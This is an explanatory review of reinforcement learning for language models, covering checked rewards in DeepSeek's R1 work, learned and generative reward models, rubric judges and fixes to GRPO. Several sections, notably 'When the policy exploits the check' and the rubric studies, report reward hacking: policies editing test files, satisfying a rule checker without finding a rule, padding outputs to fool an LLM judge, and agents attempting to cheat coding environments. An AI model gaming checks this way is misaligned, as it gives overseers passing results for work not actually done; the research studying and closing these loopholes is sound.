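Its pass@1 on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the majority answer of 16 attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. Responses grew steadily longer, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward had no term for length. Words that suggest the model is reconsidering, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and became common only after about 8,000 steps.

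Some of the late improvement came from raising the maximum response length. At step 8,200, the team doubled it from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped. Without that change, the curve might have seemed to saturate earlier.

The run took 512 Nvidia H800 processors about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 GPU-hours. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts this at 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. By the same measure, training R1-Zero and R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours in total, or about 5.5%, which is close to Lambert's estimate for R1.

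The starting score of 15.6% makes the gain look larger than it should, because the base model had not been trained to answer questions. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base and went through more conventional post-training, scored 39.2%. The gain from 39.2% to 77.9% is still far larger than any in the RLHF study. But the experiment had no matching run with a learned estimate of correctness, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from the reward and how much from the larger base model, the longer responses or the longer training.

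### Where preferences return

R1-Zero's responses were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English, and the model did poorly on ordinary requests. DeepSeek alternated supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning to make a more usable model, R1. Guo and colleagues give the scores after each stage, including those on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat test in which a language model compares each response with one from a reference model.

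| Model | Latest training stage | AIME 2024 (%) | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | reinforcement learning with checks | 77.9 | 1,444 | 24.7 |
| R1 Dev1 | fine-tuning on a few thousand readable solutions | 59.0 | 1,534 | 50.1 |
| R1 Dev2 | reinforcement learning with checks | 74.0 | 1,687 | 55.8 |
| R1 Dev3 | fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 1,746 | 62.1 |
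| R1 | reinforcement learning with checks and learned rewards | 79.8 | 2,029 | 87.6 |

The team started again from the base model and trained Dev1 on a few thousand correct R1-Zero solutions that human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 had made more readable. The next stage, which produced Dev2, repeated the R1-Zero method with an extra reward for keeping to one language. Dev2 then supplied most of the 600,000 reasoning examples used to train Dev3, and the team added 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks.

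DeepSeek brought back a preference reward model only in the final stage. It trained this model on 66,000 pairs of responses, judged by DeepSeek-V3 instead of people, and trained a separate safety model on 106,000 labelled responses. The team used these learned rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking, in which the policy earns a high reward by exploiting flaws in how the reward is measured. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell.

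This limited use of learned rewards seems to have helped a great deal. The AlpacaEval score rose by more than 25 points in the last stage, while the AIME score rose by less than 2. But the chat gain may be inflated, because the reward and the tests may share biases. DeepSeek-V3 judged the training pairs using a prompt format from Arena-Hard, a chat test that, like AlpacaEval, uses a language model as judge.

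The fall on Codeforces is DeepSeek's clearest published evidence against learned rewards. That evidence is limited, because the reward model was trained only on questions that did not involve reasoning. A model trained to predict whether code is correct, like the one in the RLHF study, might have done better.

### What a correct check leaves unsolved

If a check is always correct, the training reward is the share of training problems that the policy answers correctly. The reward cannot rise while that share falls, which rules out over-optimisation on those problems. However, a perfect check does not create a learning signal on problems that are too hard. If the policy solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, about 98% of groups of 16 attempts contain no correct answer and so provide no signal. A perfect check also does not stop the policy from memorising answers or fix an inefficient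 algorithm. Khatri and colleagues trained on maths problems with checkable answers, and pass rates on held-out problems still levelled off towards a ceiling that depended on the training recipe.

A correct answer can also follow from bad reasoning. DeepSeek's training data included 22,000 science questions with four to eight options each, so a random guess earns the full accuracy reward 12.5% to 25% of the time. When the guess is right, GRPO reinforces every token of the response, including the bad reasoning.

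The method also depends heavily on the base model. DeepSeek's early attempts with 7B and 16B models brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the models started repeating themselves as their responses grew longer. Models with 32B parameters or more did improve, but size is not the only factor. Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had specialised in mathematics, reached 22.3% on AIME after about 10,000 steps, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Even for a 32B model, imitating a stronger one worked better. Qwen2.5-32B reached 47.0% through reinforcement learning, but 72.6% when DeepSeek fine-tuned it on R1's data instead.

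### How much supervision does RLVR need?

Some earlier studies found large gains from training on a single example, or even with random rewards. A model may therefore improve after RLVR for reasons that have little to do with the check. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, investigated when this happens.

They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5B to 7B parameters and Llama 3 models with 3B and 8B on problems in mathematics, science and graph algorithms. For each model, they kept only the problems it solved in some but not all of 16 attempts. They then weakened the supervision by cutting the number of problems from 2,048 to as few as 8, by corrupting up to 90% of the reference answers, or by replacing the answers with a signal from the model itself. To corrupt an answer, they replaced it with the model's most common wrong answer,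 which is a demanding test because the reward then reinforces the mistake the model is most likely to make.

A run counted as saturated once its average training reward reached 99% of its eventual peak. With eight maths problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B saturated after 302 steps, having gained 29.7 points on MATH-500. Llama-3.2-3B saturated after 55 steps with a gain of 10.8 points, and its score then declined. At step 302, a Qwen run with 2,048 problems scored no higher on the maths tests than the run with eight. The Llama models needed at least 512 problems to generalise well.

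Wrong reference answers produced a similar contrast. Most models tolerated errors in 30% of the answers, and Qwen kept its gains in maths and science even when 70% were wrong. Llama's results got worse once half the answers were wrong. In maths, however, Llama's training reward rose almost as fast with wrong answers as with right ones, which suggests that the model was memorising them.

Rewards based on the models' own signals were poor substitutes for checking answers. Rewarding agreement with the majority answer produced lasting gains only for the Qwen model specialised in mathematics. Rewarding the model's confidence eventually made performance collapse in every setting.

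Rahman and colleagues trace the difference to whether a model's reasoning supports its answers. In mathematics, Llama often gave correct answers after reasoning that did not justify them, according to a language model used as a judge. Llama's responses were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety does not explain the failure.

Qwen and Llama differ in many ways, so comparing them can't establish the cause. The team therefore varied the training of a single model, Llama-3.2-3B. They trained one copy on 52 billion more tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned both this copy and the original on 43,500 problems, with either full reasoning or final solutions only. When RLVR used few problems, or used majority votes as the reward, only the versions fine-tuned on full reasoning learned much from it. The extra pretraining amplified this effect, and was necessary when 70% of the answers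 were wrong.

These results weaken one common argument for checked rewards. A model that gains 30 points from eight problems cannot have learned much new mathematics from them, so most of the gain must come from abilities it already had. This may also be why *T1*'s method improved the Qwen models much more than GLM-4-9B. However, the experiments used small models and much shorter runs than R1-Zero's. Accurate checks on many hard problems may matter more after the early gains.

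### When the policy exploits the check

RLVR can tolerate a fair amount of error if the errors are random. Suppose a check wrongly accepts a fraction $f_+$ of incorrect responses and wrongly rejects a fraction $f_-$ of correct ones. If the policy is correct with probability $p$, its expected reward is

$$(1-f_-)\,p + f_+(1-p) = f_+ + (1-f_+-f_-)\,p$$

With $f_+=0.1$ and $f_-=0.2$, the reward rises by 0.7 times any increase in $p$. The signal is weaker, but it still points towards correct answers. Systematic errors are the danger, because if the check always accepts a certain kind of wrong response, and the policy can produce that kind more easily than a correct one, training will favour the wrong response.

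Wrong acceptances are therefore worse than wrong rejections. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained 4B models on a task where a program could exactly grade both a decision and the reasons given for it, then degraded the reward in controlled ways. For the same amount of error, wrong acceptances did about 2.3 times as much damage as wrong rejections.

The opportunity for exploitation depends on the task. *Countdown-Code* (2026) notes that matching answers in mathematics leaves almost no loophole, because the check and the real goal are nearly the same. To study exploitation, it introduces an arithmetic puzzle in which the model can edit the test file as well as its solution. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trained a policy on this puzzle with ordinary RLVR, and the policy quickly learned to pass the tests without solving the problem.

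A policy can exploit a check without tampering with anything. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes puzzles in which a model has to find a rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Some models just listed the direction of each train, which satisfied the check even though they had found no rule. The models that did this, including GPT-5, were trained with RLVR. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which had no such training, did not do it. Comparing finished models can't isolate the cause, but controlled training runs could. Training with the original check produced the shortcut, and using a stricter check, which also required the answer to hold in a logically equivalent version of the puzzle, eliminated it.

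The problem is common in environments used to train coding agents. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites an audit which found that 323 of 1,968 command-line tasks could be passed by cheating. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes training groups of agents on shared rewards, reports that 305 fixes were merged across 114 environment repositories during a single training run. One public environment, SWE-Gym, exposed the correct fix in the project's version history. Not all the faults were loopholes, since another environment lacked programs that 982 of its tasks needed.

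Longer tasks give agents more time to find loopholes, and cheating often takes fewer tokens than doing the work. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, attempts to cheat used between 5% and 45% as many tokens as honest attempts at the same task. Agents tried to cheat on 15 of the 20 tasks that the researchers audited, but no exploit earned a reward. Careful design can therefore keep the check sound even on long tasks.

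### Better checks, and what they cost

Several of the remedies are ordinary security engineering. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), the grader rebuilds the program from source and runs it under an account that can neither read the expected outputs nor change the reward. Where the official tests are public, the grader also runs altered versions whose answers the agent has never seen. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes attacking the check with automatically generated inputs before training begins, so that developers find its defects before the policy learns to exploit them.

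Other defects appear only during training. *Gaia2* (2026), a test environment for agents, used a language model as a judge for part of its check. The policy learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code, which led the judge model to accept wrong answers. Adding a check on output style stopped this.

Generating more tests automatically is not yet an easy solution. The code audit cites a study in which only 9.21% of test suites written by language models both accepted correct patches and rejected incorrect ones.

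A learned reward can also help keep a policy from cheating a check. *Right in the Right Way* combines the test result with a reward that a second network learns by comparing the policy's responses with human demonstrations. On the arithmetic puzzle, a policy trained this way scored nearly as well as one trained on the true reward and rarely cheated, even though 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating. The method needs mostly good demonstrations, which may be hard to get for problems that people can't solve.

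Alibaba's Qwen team argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that no fixed reward stays effective as the policy improves, and that for coding agents it is now harder to verify a solution than to generate one. If so, checks lose part of their advantage over reward models. DeepSeek had wanted to avoid repeatedly retraining a reward model, but developers of coding agents now have to keep repairing their checks. A repair to a program is still easier to test than a change to a neural network, and one fix can close a loophole permanently.

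### Tasks with no answer to check

DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs from its training data because their correctness was hard to determine. Writing is even harder to check because it has no reference answer. Guo and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to succeed at any task that a verifier can evaluate effectively, no matter how difficult people find it. They say that scaling it up on complex tasks without such a verifier remains an open challenge. For those tasks, R1 relied on supervised examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

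One compromise is a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model marks as met or not. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this on medical and scientific questions, using a reference panel to judge the results independently. The weaker of two markers, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 76–82% of judgements. When it supplied the reward, the scores it gave rose sharply during training, while the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. The stronger marker, which agreed with the panel 92% of the time, reduced the exploitation but did not eliminate it.

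## The view that learned rewards can be made to scale

No program can check whether a story is moving, or whether a worried patient will understand a piece of medical advice, so a learned model has to supply the reward for such tasks. Researchers who take this view accept that reward models become unreliable as the policy moves away from their training data. But they think developers can improve reward models as they improved language models, with more data, larger networks and more computation. Earlier results give them some support. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models delay over-optimisation, and Hou and colleagues got better reasoning scores with a larger reward model.

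A reward model may become more accurate as it grows, but this does not guarantee that a policy trained against it will improve as well. Accuracy is also much easier to measure, since it requires only a fixed set of labelled comparisons, whereas measuring the effect on policies requires a new reinforcement learning run for every reward model.

### Learning preferences from forum votes

Internet forums can supply comparisons on the scale of pretraining data, which paid annotators can't. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, took pairs of replies to the same post and treated the one with more net votes as preferred. They first compared three sites, using 800,000 pairs from each. Pairs from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, produced better reward models than pairs from Reddit or Quora. A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics forum did almost as well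 on general preference tests as one trained on the whole network. The team then trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5B to 72B parameters on 15 million StackExchange pairs, using the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and a single pass through the data.

Training on more pairs helped models of every size detect planted faults, such as a factual error inserted into a good answer or a fluent answer to a different question. The loss on these tests fell as a power law. Size mattered more on tests that used questions with known answers. The 1.5B model did not generalise to any of those tests, the 7B model improved on some and got worse on harder ones such as GPQA, and the 72B model improved on all of them.

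On matters of taste, more data did not help at any model size. The tests used votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers, along with ratings by trained annotators and judgements by GPT-4. On all three, the loss soon stopped falling or began to rise. This is a problem for the case for learned rewards, because they are needed to judge taste, which a program can't do.

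Wang, Lin and colleagues suspect that their reward model and the human test labels came to differ over style. Early in training, the model correctly judged 82% of the pairs in which people preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of those in which people preferred the shorter one. It gradually learned to rely less on length, while many of the test labels still favoured long and heavily formatted answers. When the team corrected statistically for style, the 72B model did better than the 7B one on the human labels. More training data still did not improve the results, and the team could not fully explain why.

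They also tested the effect on a policy by using GRPO to train QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, against each of two 72B reward models. Both reward models were trained on the same in-house preference data, but one had first been trained on the forum votes. With that reward model, the policy scored 78.1 instead of 73.5 on creative writing and 64.5 instead of 56.6 on programming, but its AlpacaEval score barely changed (91.0 instead of 90.9). Training on votes first therefore helped the policy, but a single comparison at one size can't show that 30 million pairs would help more than 15 million. The closest thing to a scaling curve comes from best-of-256 selection, where the results were mixed. The answers that the 72B model picked kept improving on Arena-Hard up to about 10 million pairs, but were best on AlpacaEval after only 0.6 million.

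Aouad and colleagues derived a formula by which increasing the number of comparisons from 300,000 to 15 million raises the achievable gain in true reward by only about 15%. But their analysis also suggests that noisy labels such as votes are tolerable, because random noise changes the constant in the formula but not the rate of growth.

Reward models can also be trained on different information. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) built one from users' replies to a chatbot. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 17% expressed dissatisfaction, 1% expressed satisfaction and the rest gave no clear verdict. Filtering a much larger set left 186,000 usable examples. The reward model's accuracy rose with the number of examples. For the same number of examples, accuracy was higher when they came from ten times as many people.

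Small errors in such data can matter a lot. Some users had complained when the chatbot rightly refused a dangerous request. Correcting 572 of the resulting labels raised a 4B reward model's accuracy at recognising proper refusals from 28.5% to 90.4%, although its accuracy on harmless requests fell from 97% to 72%. The team also used the reward model for online DPO, in which the policy writes two new responses to each prompt and learns from the reward model's choice between them. This improved the policy's mathematics, instruction following and creative writing. However, the curves for data and users measure the reward model's accuracy, not the policy's quality.

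### Learning to tell policies apart

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, wanted a pretraining task for reward models that needs no preferences at all. Their method, POLAR, starts from a known property of the RLHF objective. The policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

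and taking logarithms gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

A reward function is therefore equivalent to a description of how the ideal policy differs from the starting one. Dou and colleagues conclude that a reward model should first learn to recognise differences between policies in general. For each prompt they take two responses, $a_1$ and $a_2$, from one language model and a third, $b$, from another. The reward model reads two responses together, and training pushes it to score the pair from the same source higher:

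$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\psi(x,a_1,a_2) - r_\psi(x,a_1,b)\big)\big]$$

Since nobody has to label the data, its supply is limited only by how much text the models generate. The reward model then learns human preferences in a short round of fine-tuning. Annotators rank three responses to a prompt, and the same loss applies, with the best as $a_1$, the second best as $a_2$ and the worst as $b$. During reinforcement learning, the reward for a rollout is its score when paired with a reference answer, so every training prompt needs a good reference.

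The team trained five reward models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters and fitted two power laws to their validation loss, one in the number of parameters $N$ and one in the training compute $C$:

$$L = 0.9\,N^{-0.0425}, \qquad L = 2.4\,C^{-0.0342}$$

Both curves fit closely, explaining about 99% of the variation, but they are shallow. Increasing parameters tenfold lowers the loss by 9%, and increasing compute tenfold lowers it by 8%. The loss measures errors in telling policies apart, so the curves do not show how good a policy trained with each reward model would be.

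The team used PPO to train four policies against two larger POLAR models and several conventional reward models. The strongest conventional model was WorldPM-72B fine-tuned on a public preference dataset. The table gives average scores over 20 benchmarks.

| Policy | Before training | With WorldPM-72B | With POLAR-1.8B | With POLAR-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B | 56.5 | 60.5 | 62.6 | 63.2 |
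| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.4 | 49.6 | 52.7 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0 | 58.8 | 60.4 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.5 | 67.2 | 68.6 | 70.5 |

The 7B POLAR reward model produced a better policy than the 1.8B one in all four cases, by about half a point for two of the policies and by 3.6 points for Llama. This is direct evidence that a policy can benefit from a larger reward model, though two sizes are too few to fit a curve. The two reward models had predicted human preferences about equally well, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown the difference.

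Part of POLAR's lead over the conventional reward models comes from the reference answers, which the others were trained without. With a conventional 7B reward model trained on the same human rankings, the InternLM3-8B policy scored 59.7. Adding references raised this to 60.8, and adding POLAR's pretraining raised it to 63.2. Fine-tuning the policy directly on the references left it at 56.4, about where it started, so the gains did not come just from copying them.

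The same experiment weakens the case for larger reward models. Going from 1.8B to 7B parameters added 2.1 points with the conventional reward model but only 0.6 with POLAR. For this policy, then, the main effect of POLAR's pretraining was to make a small reward model nearly as good as a large one.

### Judges that write before they score

A conventional reward model gives a response the same score every time, so running it again on a hard case achieves nothing. A *generative reward model* writes an assessment and then gives a score or a preference. Developers can use more compute on each reward by having the model write a longer assessment or judge the same response several times.

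Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, built such a judge at DeepSeek. It writes the principles that matter for the prompt, critiques each response against them, and then scores each response from 1 to 10. The team trained it with GRPO, using a reward of 1 when it gave the best response the highest score and −1 otherwise. To use more compute, they sampled several judgements and added up the scores. They could also use a second, conventional reward model to predict which judgements were sound, and count only the better half.

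With 27B parameters, the judge averaged 67.9 on four reward model benchmarks with one sample, 70.6 with 8 and 71.0 with 32. Filtering raised the last two figures to 72.0 and 72.8. Most of the gain came from the first eight samples. On one of the benchmarks, the 27B judge with 32 samples matched a 671B judge trained in the same way. A conventional reward model of the same size was still better at recognising correct answers to problems with known solutions, scoring 66.7 against the judge's 59.8 without repeated sampling. Liu and colleagues did not train a policy with their judge, and name this as future work.

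In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a generative and a conventional reward model on the same comparisons. The generative model was much better at ranking responses, but policies trained on the two were almost equally good. The researchers attribute this to how developers turn the generative model's verdict into a number. The usual reward is the probability that the model assigns to the word for "this response is better" when it compares a response with a reference. Once the model has written out its reasoning, this probability is close to 0 or 1, so it no longer distinguishes a narrow win from a clear one.

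Their alternative uses only the rankings. In the version they call self-competitive ranking, the judge compares the rollouts for a prompt with one another, and each rollout's reward is proportional to its number of wins:

$$r(x,y_i) = \alpha\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}[\,y_i \text{ beats } y_j\,]$$

Four rollouts with 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins get GRPO advantages of about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. If the verdicts form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), the method drops those with the least support across repeated votes until a consistent order remains. The other version compares each rollout with a few *anchors*, responses from a fixed reference policy, and counts how many the rollout beats. With 16 rollouts and four anchors, this takes 64 judgements instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair of rollouts.

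Unlike an ordinary reward, the average reward in self-competitive ranking cannot rise during training, because the total number of wins in a group is always the same. It therefore does not measure progress. With anchors the average can rise, but the learning signal vanishes once every rollout beats every anchor.

With an 8B judge and Llama-3.1-8B as the policy, the score on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 27.4% before reinforcement learning to 33.2% with the conventional reward model, 35.8% with the judge's probabilities and 39.4% with anchors. Taking the majority of eight votes for each comparison raised this to 41.3%. On MATH-500, where a program can check the answers, the score rose from 41.2% with probabilities to 48.6% with anchors and voting, so the gain does not come merely from one language model rating another's answers too highly. In a second setting, where the policy answered without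 reasoning first, taking eight votes made no difference on AlpacaEval.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues then varied the number of votes and anchors, training a new policy each time. This is one of the few tests of whether policies improve as the judge uses more compute. The policies did improve, but by less with each increase. Eight or 16 anchors gave most of the benefit, and with 256 the results levelled off or fell slightly, perhaps because many anchors were nearly alike.

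### More accurate judges can train worse policies

Raychev and colleagues ran the broadest test of judges as a source of rewards, in creative writing. They used online DPO to train Qwen3 policies with 0.6B to 8B parameters against judges with 0.6B to 14B. Their gold standard was a 32B model trained on Reddit votes, which matched 79% of held-out votes.

Some of their judges wrote out reasoning and others gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold standard more often at every size, but the verdict-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. With 4B judges and a 4B policy, the policy trained against the reasoning judge peaked at 803 Elo points as measured by the gold standard, then fell to 501. The policy trained against the verdict-only judge reached 961. Some half-trained reasoning judges also produced better policies than later, more accurate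 versions of the same judges.

With the policy fixed at 4B, its writing kept improving as the judges that gave only a verdict got larger, even when they were larger than the policy. The pattern was less regular for reasoning judges.

These results suggest that *RRC*'s explanation is incomplete. The reasoning judges still lost their advantage under online DPO, which uses only the judge's choice between two responses and so does not need to treat a probability as a score. Their errors may have been easier for the policy to exploit. But they were also trained differently from the other judges, by GRPO rather than imitation. The gold standard was also a model that gave only a verdict, and it may have favoured policies trained by similar judges. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

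### Written criteria

With a rubric, the judge checks which items on a list each response meets instead of deciding which response is better overall. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which helped establish the method, a language model writes the list for each question using a reference answer. The model marks each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and gives it a weight. *Open Rubric System* (2026) instead adapts the criteria to each pair of responses the judge compares.

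In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI computed the reward from the weights $w_k$ and the judge's decisions $g_k$, with $g_k=1$ if item $k$ holds and 0 if it doesn't:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Suppose a rubric has two desirable items with weights 5 and 3 and one fault with weight −2. A response that satisfies only the first item and avoids the fault scores $(5+2)/10 = 0.7$.

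The study measured exploitation as the share of the policy's newly earned credits that all three members of a stronger panel rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger judge. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. A more accurate judge thus postponed saturation, at least over this length of training. A larger policy did not remove the problem, since models with 14B and 32B parameters exploited the weak judge in much the same way as the 7B one.

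But even correct marking did not improve the responses overall. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the medical policy trained with the strong judge to its starting model on 85.8% of prompts, but without them it preferred the starting model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised the policy's scores by 1.1 points for completeness but lowered them by 0.9 for factual correctness and 2.9 for conciseness.

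Mahmoud and colleagues think the contents of the rubrics are responsible. About 90% of the weight went to things a response should contain and only 9% to things it should avoid. Listing every way an answer can mislead or ramble is much harder than listing the facts a good answer mentions, and a better judge can't correct for faults the rubrics leave out.

They did find a low-compute way to tell when to stop training. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely those responses became when the rubric was removed. As the policy learned to meet the criteria unprompted, this gap narrowed. The gap followed the panel's scores closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and stopped narrowing at about the time real improvement stopped, although the training reward was still rising.

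### Combining judges with checks

Developers can use different kinds of reward for different tasks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in which using both checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone.

Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance recorded how long different rewards remained useful in the same run. Their 2025 paper, *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes PPO training of models with about 25B and 150B parameters. Programs checked some tasks, for example by running code. For reasoning problems with known solutions, a generative reward model compared the policy's response with the solution. For everything else, it compared the response with an earlier one that a Bradley–Terry reward model had picked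 as the best of several.

In their first attempt, the team added 5 million new prompts to an original set of 1 million, but performance did not improve. The overall test score peaked at around step 3,500 and then declined. Scores on tasks checked by a program kept rising throughout training, while scores on tasks graded by the judge rose only until about step 2,800 when it could see a correct solution and about step 2,100 when it could not.

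The judge rated the policy's response above the reference on about 90% of the new prompts. When the researchers read these responses, they found that many were worse, and that exploitation was most frequent and severe where rewards were highest. The policy's responses also became steadily less varied. Shen and colleagues regard this loss of diversity as a separate limit on scaling, because repairing a reward model with new labels does not restore the variety the policy has lost.

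Their method, Pre-PPO, selects the prompts on which the policy is least likely to exploit the judge. They ranked the new prompts by reward within each subject, kept the 10% with the lowest rewards and added these to the original million. They also started training on programming, then added mathematics and later the full mixture, so that the policy learned from the most reliable rewards first.

The two changes together raised the average score from 37.7 to 38.8 for the smaller model and from 49.7 to 50.8 for the larger one. On a harder set of tests, the gains were 1.2 and 1.4 points. Human raters also preferred the new version of the larger model, scoring it 67.6 against 64.4, but its gain of 2.5 points in creative writing was not statistically significant. The smaller model levelled off after about 2,000 steps of ordinary training but kept improving until step 4,000 when trained on the selected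 prompts.

So careful selection prolonged the useful part of training, but the method does not produce better policies from more data. Results got worse when the team kept 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10%. Training also did not make full use of the reward model, since RLHF did only about as well as drawing five responses from the fine-tuned model and keeping the one with the highest reward. Hou and colleagues had found a similar shortfall against this kind of best-of-N sampling.

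## The view that the training recipe sets the ceiling

Hou and colleagues, and later Shen and colleagues, found that their reward models were better at identifying good responses than reinforcement learning was at training the policy to write them. This suggests that some plateaus come from how training updates the policy. Even when the reward is accurate and the base model could learn more, a policy may stop improving because the update leaves out useful tokens, the rollouts are out of date, or rounding errors distort the probabilities.

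Early evidence for this view came from an attempt to repeat a DeepSeek experiment. DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning to raise Qwen2.5-32B to 47% on the 2024 AIME. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried plain GRPO on the same base model and reached only 30%. *DAPO* (2025) describes five changes they made that raised the score to 50%, in half as many training steps as DeepSeek used.

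| Recipe, with each change added to the ones before | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Leave truncated responses out of the update | 36 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| Penalise excess length gradually | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight | 42 |
| Replace prompts that give no signal | 50 |

The base model stayed the same, and the reward was still a check on the final answer, with only a length penalty added. Most of the 20-point gain therefore came with other changes to the recipe. The table is a less reliable guide to the value of each change, because the team added them in only one order and AIME has only 30 problems.

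### Repairs to GRPO

The first fix was for responses that hit the length limit, which plain GRPO penalized as failures even when the reasoning up to that point was sound. The team initially left these responses out of the update. They later added a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily up to the 20,480-token limit.

Another problem was a rapid fall in *entropy*, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Some groups of responses became nearly identical, which left GRPO little to compare. The researchers attribute the fall to PPO's clipping rule. With the usual limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 stops contributing to the gradient once its probability passes 0.012. For a token at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability. Training can therefore keep making likely tokens more likely,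 but it raises the probability of unlikely ones slowly.

DAPO raises the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28 but keeps the lower one at 0.2, because loosening it would let training push the probability of unlikely tokens to zero. A token whose probability rises by the maximum in every batch needs about 22 batches to get from 0.01 to 0.5 under the old upper limit, and about 16 under the new one.

GRPO also averages the loss within each response before averaging over responses. A token in a 10,000-token response therefore has a tenth of the influence of one in a 1,000-token response, so the update hardly discourages long stretches of repetition or gibberish. Giving all tokens equal weight added only one point on AIME but made training more stable.

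The last change brought the largest gain. DAPO discards prompts whose 16 responses are all correct or all wrong, since they give GRPO no signal, and samples new ones until the batch is full. This requires generating more responses, but the policy reached the same score sooner.

The Chinese developer MiniMax found that a higher clipping limit was not enough. In *MiniMax-M1* (2025), its paper on a 456B-parameter reasoning model, the team made 16 updates on each batch of rollouts. Words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often begin a new line of reasoning, were rare in the base model. The first update could raise their probabilities past the limit, after which they contributed nothing to the other 15.

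MiniMax's remedy, CISPO, limits a token's weight instead of dropping the token. In the version that Khatri and colleagues later used, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_{i}|y_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\mathrm{sg}\big(\min(\rho_{i,t},\,\epsilon_{\max})\big)\,A_i\,\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})\right]$$

where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, $|y_i|$ is the length of response $i$, and sg tells the software to treat the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient. Suppose that a useful token has risen from 0.01 to 0.03. Its ratio of 3 is far above DAPO's limit of 1.28, so DAPO ignores it for the rest of the batch. With $\epsilon_{\max}=5$, CISPO keeps it with a weight of 3, and if the ratio reached 10 the weight would be 5. The drawbacks are a slightly biased gradient and no firm limit on how far one token's probability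 can move. In MiniMax's test on Qwen2.5-32B, CISPO matched DAPO's AIME score in half as many steps.

Alibaba's Qwen team thought the ratio itself was the problem. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that the ratio is meant to correct for rollouts that come from an older policy. That correction relies on averaging over many samples, but GRPO has only one sampled token at each position. The ratio therefore adds noise, which accumulates over long responses. The team saw runs collapse, and going back to an earlier checkpoint and retuning the settings did not rescue them.

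Their method, GSPO, uses one ratio for the whole response:

$$s_i(\theta) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If it passes a limit, GSPO drops the entire response from the update. The limits have to be very close to 1, and Zheng and colleagues set them 0.0003 below and 0.0004 above. At the upper limit, a 1,000-token response has become about 1.5 times as likely as before, and a 10,000-token response about 55 times as likely.

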